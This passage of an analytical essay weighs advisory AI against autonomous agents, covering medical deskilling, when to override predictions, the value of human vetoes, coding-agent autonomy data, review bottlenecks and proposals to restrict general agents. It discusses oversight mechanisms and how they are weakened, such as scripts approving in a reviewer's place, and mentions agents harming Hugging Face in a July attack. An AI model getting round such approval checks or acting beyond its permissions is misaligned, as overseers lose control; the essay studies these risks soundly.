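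Something other than lost skill may explain the fall in unaided detection. Nobody assigned the periods at random, and the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. The last row of the table also shows that doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill in unaided work can't easily explain that, but busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain both falls. The doctors also kept doing nearly half of their examinations unaided, so if they did lose skill, that practice was not enough to prevent it.

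Top chess players' unaided moves have mostly improved over the decades in which engines spread. These players train with engines but compete without them, then use an engine to find their mistakes. Colonoscopists may be missing this kind of practice. They could get it if the screen delayed its marks for a few seconds, so that they had to look first and then saw what they had missed. If the marks appear at once, the doctor has little reason to search.

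### Hands, errors and aims

In human execution, a person supplies hands, catches errors and decides what is wanted. Better advice affects each job differently.

People remain useful for physical work as long as no machine can do it, and an excellent predictor can't steer a camera through a bowel. But as advice improves, mistakes in carrying it out cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose advice is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the person carries it out badly in 2 per cent. Execution then causes about a sixth of the failures. If the advice improves until it is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of cases, execution causes about 95 per cent of them. In correspondence chess, where the player only has to enter the move, an entry error helped to decide a world title. The usual remedy for execution errors is a narrow controller, such as a surgical robot with one task.

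People can also refuse to act on a machine's advice. Someone who wanted to use a predictor to seize power would need many people to carry out its plans, and some would refuse. Replacing those people with machines removes that check, however good the advice is.

Catching errors is the job that loses value fastest. Consider a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the predictor's advice has probability *q* of being right, that the person alone is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the odds that it is the predictor are

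*q*(1 − *p*) : (1 − *q*)*p*

These odds favour the predictor whenever *q* is greater than *p*, so the person should override the advice only when the predictor's stated confidence is lower than the person's reliability. For example, a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time should override an answer given with 60 per cent confidence, but not one given with 90 per cent.

The table shows what happens if the doctor ignores this rule and backs their own view in half of all disagreements, chosen at random.

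| Advice is right | Advice is right when the two disagree | Result if the doctor always follows it | Result if the doctor overrides half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 84.5% |

The same habit causes a loss of 5 percentage points with the weakest predictor and 14.5 with the strongest. This increase fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, and it occurs even if the doctor gets no worse.

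People have one advantage that the assumption of independent errors leaves out. A nurse may know that the chart on the screen belongs to the patient in the next bed. The nurse is almost certainly right about this, and the predictor's confidence is worthless because its prediction is about the wrong patient. The sensible response is to give the predictor this information and run it again. People will keep catching this kind of error as long as they have information the predictor lacks, but cameras and better records will gradually reduce this advantage.

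Deciding what is wanted is a different kind of work. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has cancer, and her doctor asks which treatment gives her the best chance of being alive in a year. The predictor gives 62 per cent for chemotherapy and 55 per cent for care that only relieves symptoms. Even if both figures are accurate, she may prefer the lower chance if it means more time at home and avoids months in hospital. Better predictions of survival can't settle that choice, because the doctor's question left out what else she cares about.

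Chess players don't have to choose an aim during a game, because the rules fix it. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from chess to medicine. But people do choose the rules, and correspondence players set about choosing a new aim after engines made the old one nearly pointless. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at about 98 per cent in many correspondence tournaments and announces a trial of a new scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and a level draw scores 2–2.

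### The obedient executor

A doctor who follows every recommendation in effect turns the predictor into an agent, like the driver who obeys every arrow in the app. A doctor who often overrides the advice avoids this, but the table above shows how much worse patients would do. As predictors improve, following their advice makes more sense and the person's judgement adds less, so relying on people to carry out the advice seems either to create an agent or to waste good advice.

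The first half of the dilemma is right about the structure of the combined system but does little to show how dangerous the system is. The system acts at the speed of a doctor, within the limits of what a doctor may do, and towards an aim that someone has written down as a question. If the predictor is trustworthy, the main risk is in the choice of question. If the hospital asks only about survival after a year, the obedient doctor will reliably prescribe chemotherapy to the woman of 82. Someone can ask her what she wants without disputing the predictor's odds.

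That suggests a solution in which people defer to the machine on facts but choose the aims themselves. The doctor accepts the predictions of 62 and 55 per cent, losing none of the predictor's value, and the patient decides what to do with them. Overriding the machine does harm only when the person rejects the prediction itself. This arrangement could still fail if people stop noticing disastrous advice or if the choice of aims passes to the machine.

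### Is a rarely used veto worth keeping?

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 recommendations a year, one of which would be a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm, and each good recommendation blocked causes one unit. A doctor who catches half of the disasters prevents 500 units of harm a year on average. If the same doctor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the good advice, that causes 100 units, for a net gain of 400. If habit and lost skill cut the catch rate to 5 per cent, the doctor's veto prevents 50 units and still causes 100, so the hospital would be better off without it.

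A better predictor creates the same problem. If disasters become ten times rarer, a doctor who still catches half of them saves only 50 units and still loses 100 through wrong blocks. The veto is then worth having only if the doctor uses it much less often. At one wrong block in 1,000, the loss falls to 10, which is less than the 50 saved. So a rarely used veto still matters, provided the doctor can still recognise a disaster after years in which nothing went wrong.

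Hospitals can counter this by planting false recommendations among the real ones, as airports show screeners images of weapons that aren't there, and recording how many the staff catch. If one in 200 recommendations were planted, a doctor who sees 20 a day would get about two false ones a month. Hospitals can also make it easy to veto a recommendation. A worried doctor can take a minute to ask "what would happen if her kidneys are worse than the record shows?", and if the predictor is honest, its answer will show whether the advice changes. A guardrail will catch an easily described harm, such as a dose ten times too high, more reliably than a tired person, so the human veto is most useful for harms that nobody thought to describe.

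### Can the choice of aims pass to the machine?

A prediction can sometimes stand in for a patient's own choice. Unconscious patients can't choose, so relatives usually choose for them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined studies that compared relatives' guesses with what patients said they wanted, and found that the guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. A predictor that knew the patient's history might do better. If it did, refusing to consult it out of respect for human choice would mean going against patients' wishes more often.

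Healthy people may do the same voluntarily. Someone might ask which job would make them happier in five years and follow the honest answer, then do the same when deciding where to live and whether to have children. They would still aim to be satisfied, but would rely on the predictor to judge what will satisfy them. The advice may be good, but a life that a person would have approved of is not obviously the same as one that they chose, even if the predictions are accurate. The decisions remain theirs in the sense that they can stop asking, which a general agent with authority over their affairs might not allow.

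People lose control of most aims less visibly, when others write the questions. A doctor with 20 patients can ask each of them what they want, but a health service that handles ten million decisions a year needs a standard question. Whoever writes that question decides how much a month of life counts against a month of pain. The predictor may show that the question gives results few patients would accept, but only if somebody asks it to predict those results. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the results with what patients say they wanted, and have the authority to change the question.

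Chess players have kept that authority. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats professional chess as a model case for superhuman AI, which has changed what the game means to its players. Yet people still play one another, for reasons unrelated to finding the best move. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary rounds of the correspondence championship rose by about 23 per cent in 2026.

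## Software work: the cost of human approval and the pull of competition

Correspondence chess players can agree on how much machine help to allow because they all play under one federation's rules. Software companies have no such federation, and many have moved from AI that suggests code to general agents that write, test and install it. Agents have spread further in software than in any other field, so it is the best place to see what people would lose by using only a predictor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API.

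### From pasted code to agents that work alone

Suppose an online shop's discount code works twice when it should work once. A developer can use AI to fix the bug in several ways, each leaving the developer less to do than the last.

1. The developer describes the fault to an AI, reads the code it suggests, pastes the code into the program and runs the tests.
2. The developer starts a coding agent, which searches the shop's files, edits them and runs the tests, but asks for permission before each action.
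3. The developer turns on automatic approval, lets the agent work and reads the finished change.
4. A program takes faults from the shop's list of complaints and starts an agent on each. The developer steps in only when something fails, which the software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls "management by exception".

In the first arrangement, a human runs the commands. In the others, an AI that can run any command on the computer is close to a general agent, because nobody could list in advance everything it might do.

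Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that they have switched to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

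People also supervise less as the work gets harder. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. On the public interface, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

When Anthropic measured its runs, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures for OpenAI's rival product, Codex. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours a day. The busiest 1 per cent had it working for about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents run at once. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time. OpenAI was studying its own product, but the gap between its staff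 and its customers suggests how much further the practice could spread.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, which investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases task length on how long skilled professionals take to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model tries every task six times, and METR estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which is called its time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours in much less time.

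*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend held for another year, the length would reach about ten working weeks.

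Models did much worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Agents also finish much less when they work inside a company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' requests without help.

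| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. Using 80 per cent reliability instead of 50, he derives a time horizon of 26.7 hours from the benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

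Both sets of numbers can be right, although Naam takes the gap between them as a reason to distrust the forecasts. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Company work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of an old program, and some requests may be impossible. The gap partly reflects what people still supply. They could give a predictor the same information, so the gap does not favour agents over advisers.

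### What agents add to productivity

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises the controlled experiments on earlier tools, which had conflicting results. In one laboratory study, developers finished a small task 55.8 per cent faster with an AI assistant. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at three large companies, those using AI completed 26 per cent more tasks. But 16 experienced programmers working on their own mature projects took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown is better evidence about how well people judge their own productivity than about today's agents.

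That makes surveys hard to interpret. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers reported saving a median of nine hours a week. About half of those who described how they lost time named wrong or low-quality output, including output that only looked right. Agents had increased mental load for 31 per cent of respondents and reduced it for 51 per cent. Forty-four respondents described work they had done in the past month only because an agent existed. Only one said the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. Much of the rest was exploration or jobs that people had been putting off, so a company that gave up agents would mostly lose work it had previously chosen not to do.

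Agents also sometimes bring no gains. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two trial days in industry on which engineers mostly did no better with agents, except on a highly repetitive piece of code they already understood. Their inexperience with agents explains part of the result, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

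The largest effect comes from the companies that build the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

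### How a human step limits speed

Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes, including 10 minutes to decide whether the result is good enough to use. A machine can speed up the other 90 minutes but can't shorten those 10. Let *h* be the share of the original time that a person still has to spend, and *s* the factor by which the machine speeds up the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

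As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. If *h* is 0.1, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however good the machine is. This is Amdahl's law. Branwen applies it to high-frequency trading in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision limits the speed-up to a factor of two.

| Machine's speed on its part | Time with the person's 10 minutes | Time without them | Gain from removing the person |
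|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 min | 90 min | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 min | 9 min | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 min | 0.9 min | 12 times |

The person does the same job in every row, but the gain from removing that person rises from almost nothing to twelvefold as the machine improves. A company that sensibly keeps human approval today may therefore find it very expensive in two years.

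Running many agents at once does not raise the limit. A developer working alone could do 4.8 of these jobs in an eight-hour day. If agents do everything except the 10-minute decision, the developer can approve 48, which is again ten times as many. A company can produce more by hiring more reviewers, but the limit per person stays the same.

The limit rises if the human part takes less time. A trustworthy predictor could identify the three lines of code most likely to be wrong, or estimate the odds that a change will break the payment page. If that cuts the decision from 10 minutes to 2, the limit rises to 50. Some decisions are harder to shorten this way, such as whether a customer who returns the goods should get the discount code back, because someone at the shop has to choose.

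Waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself. If an agent finishes at six in the evening and the reviewer arrives at nine the next morning, there is a 15-hour wait before a 10-minute decision.

Evidence from software companies supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation now gets 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. In the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Johnston and colleagues cite research from outside OpenAI that similarly concludes that large gains on single tasks lead to smaller gains in finished products, because people downstream become the bottleneck.

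### One reviewer and too many requests

A reviewer who needs six minutes on average to read a request from an agent can handle ten an hour. If five agents each send three requests an hour, 15 requests arrive every hour, the reviewer reads ten, and the queue grows by five. After an eight-hour day, 40 requests are waiting, which would take four more hours to read.

Delays grow well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to read, the average time from sending a request to getting a decision is 60/(10 − *a*) minutes, where *a* is the number of requests arriving each hour.

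| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

Rejected work makes this worse because it has to be reviewed again. If the reviewer returns a quarter of all requests for correction, each new request needs 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, readings on average. Eight new requests an hour then require 10.7 readings, and a reviewer who looked comfortably busy can never catch up. *Queue & AI* (2026) studies this kind of workflow, in which faster tasks can slow the whole process because more work and rework compete for the same people's attention.

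The company can make the agents wait, which limits their speed again. Otherwise, it can ask the reviewer to read faster or let some requests through unread.

Reading faster is tempting because it causes no visible problems. Suppose 2 per cent of requests contain a serious fault, and a reviewer who reads a request for *t* minutes has a 1 − e^(−*t*/4) chance of spotting it. A day's 120 requests then contain 2.4 serious faults on average. A reviewer who spends 4 minutes on each request finds 63 per cent of these faults, and so approves nearly one seriously faulty request a day.

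A trustworthy predictor makes the third option much better. Suppose it gives 20 of the 120 requests an 11.5 per cent chance each of a serious fault, and the other 100 a 0.1 per cent chance each. The reviewer spends 24 minutes on each of the 20 and catches almost every fault in them. A program approves the rest, which contain on average one serious fault every ten days. With the same reviewer working the same hours, about an eighth as many faults get through.

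But nobody has read the 100 approved changes, and after a year nobody may understand the program. The reviewer has also gone from approving actions to supervising a machine that acts, as in Osmani's last stage. The risk stays low because people can usually undo mistakes in software. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A long series of harmless-looking steps can still add up to something harmful, as it did at Hugging Face, so a guardrail has to check the whole sequence as well as each step.

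### The debate over tools and agents

Long before coding agents existed, writers argued about whether advisory AI could compete. Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, developed the idea from his exchange with Tallinn. He argued that working out the best action and carrying it out are separate steps, so programmers can have an AI do only the first. He called an AI that only displays its answer a tool, and thought it should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI is AI with general abilities at or above human level). Yudkowsky replied the same year, partly by pointing to the many machines that people already let act without approval.

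*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues, against Karnofsky, that agents will have an economic advantage over tools because people pay for results, and waiting for a person's approval slows results down. It also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to gather learns more from the same resources. Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice.

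The proof is correct within its scope, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. Many of the choices on Branwen's list, such as which parts of a document to concentrate on, happen inside the computer. A predictor can make those choices without acting on the world, so they give an agent an advantage over a very simple tool but not over the kind Bengio's group proposes.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered another route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of those tasks would be creating new services. Together, the services could do everything a general agent could, including AI research, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

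In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to a machine that does heavy lifting for whoever directs it. He argues that most of a model's intellectual ability comes from training it to predict text, and that whatever turns it into an agent is a thin layer on top.

Events have supported Branwen's economic claim most clearly. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text and code that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, the company's two main products. Its share was 63.3 per cent among business customers and 16.5 per cent among individual users. OpenAI's staff had unlimited use of both products, and nearly all of them chose to delegate work to Codex. Karnofsky's picture still described most of the public, since fewer than 1 per cent of individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. But that figure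 understates the change, because ChatGPT itself used an outside tool, such as a web search, in about a fifth of its turns.

The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. That favours Branwen and counts against Barak, because prediction alone did not produce today's best programming models. But when Jaffe and Sherburn separated choosing experiments from running them, the model did no worse. A system may need to practise acting to learn, yet lose little if it only gives advice afterwards. No one has tested at this scale whether a predictor can reach the same skill without being rewarded for results.

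Drexler was right that people would give agents bounded tasks. The share of Codex users who use reusable instructions for particular tasks rose from 5.4 to 26.6 per cent between March and June 2026. But he expected specialised systems, whereas companies mostly use one general model for everything from legal drafting to debugging. Johnston and colleagues also cite a finding that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out a chain of neighbouring steps, which argues against dividing work into small services with a person between them.

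People who favored AI tools over agents were largely right that advisory AI could be extremely useful, but wrong to expect people to stop there. It is technically possible for a company to use AI only as an adviser, but few will do so for long if their rivals let AI act on its own.

### Need and advantage

The online shop can fix its discount code with advice alone. The repair takes longer, but the delay doesn't put the shop out of business. Few software jobs must be done faster than people can act, and narrow controllers can handle most of those. For example, a program can restore the previous version when a new one crashes. By the test applied to driving, software work leaves little or no need for a general agent.

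Doing without agents would still cost money. A country whose economy grows by 2 per cent a year becomes 49 per cent richer in 20 years, while one growing by 3 per cent becomes 81 per cent richer. If agents accounted for the difference, the country without them would be considerably poorer than it could have been, but still richer than it is now.

A fair objection is that slower growth leaves less money for medical research and clean water, which leads to deaths, and deaths are more than a disadvantage. The distinction between need and advantage is still useful because it shows where to look for substitutes. A government can fund a neglected treatment directly, with people and predictors doing the work, but no amount of funding would let a person react to a missile in two seconds.

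Competition works differently. Suppose two software firms share a market, and the table gives one firm's profit in invented units.

| | Rival uses only advisers | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses only advisers | 50 | 20 |
| Firm uses agents | 80 | 40 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more with agents. Both therefore adopt them and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had held back. Inspections could keep two states that fear each other's defensive agents from deploying them, because each state is safer holding back as long as the other does. The firms' problem is harder, because each would gain by switching to agents even if it knew its rival had not.

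Customers may welcome the switch, since they gain part of what the firms lose through lower prices. A case for restraint therefore has to rest on harm to others, such as the harm the agents in the July attack did to Hugging Face, rather than on the firms' profits.

Competitive pressure to use agents is strongest in AI development itself. If a rival gave up agents and kept to the old pace while Anthropic moved twice as fast, the rival would fall another year behind each year, measured at the old pace. Companies are already paying for that speed. OpenAI put the median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day in August, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users by November.

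### Proposals to do without general agents

The fullest proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, which Aguirre calls tools, and he expects them to deliver most of the benefits. Bengio similarly argues that removing one component of agency removes most of the danger.

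Aguirre proposes counting computing power and capping it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The cap on running a model would allow 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training at that rate would reach the training cap in about 116 days. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

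A cap limits how intelligent a model can become, but it can't stop someone from putting a permitted model in a loop and letting it act. Liability can address that, but only if the victim can find out whose agent did the damage, which Hugging Face did not know at first.

The best-known proposals of 2026 would restrict less. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed in November that developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both proposals concern how fast a few companies use agents to improve AI, and neither would affect the shop's coding agent. That makes them easier to enforce, but they would still allow general agents.

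After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, which shows that a company can stop for a while when it decides to. But a narrow rule in August, which restricted its Astra models to more secure computers, mostly moved work to models it did not cover. Within a week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, while use by other models rose enough to make up about 85 per cent of the fall. A ban on one kind of agent would probably also shift work elsewhere unless it covered the next best substitute.

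A rule on how people use AI would need a way to tell an agent from an adviser. Product names don't help, since ChatGPT sometimes acts and 40 per cent of Codex turns used no outside tool. A regulator could instead require a person's approval before any action outside a sealed test environment, and have the companies that run the models keep the records. Those companies can see each action, but Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests on its public interface into one session, or see whether a person reviews the results later. Developers would therefore have to label each session and attach the approvals. Because a script can click "approve" in a person's place, inspectors would also need to plant faults and check whether reviewers catch them.

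Penalties would have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and good detection matters more than harsh punishment. In the example of the two firms, a firm that secretly switches to agents gains 30. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed 300, which is six times the firm's honest profit and might bankrupt it. If they catch six in ten, a fine of just over 50 is enough.

Detection is feasible at the largest companies, which own the data centres and already measure their agents closely. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Relying on consent is a weak approach, because when METR visited Anthropic, the company decided what the public could read. Inspectors would need a legal right to report what they find, at least to the government.

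Detection is much harder for open-weight models running on private computers. At most, a government can limit these models' abilities before release, as Aguirre's caps would, and other countries would have to adopt the same limit. A programmer who runs such a model at home to repair a discount code would probably escape notice under any of these rules, and would do little harm. The rules would matter most for the few organisations that can run thousands of agents at once, which also have the most to gain by breaking them.
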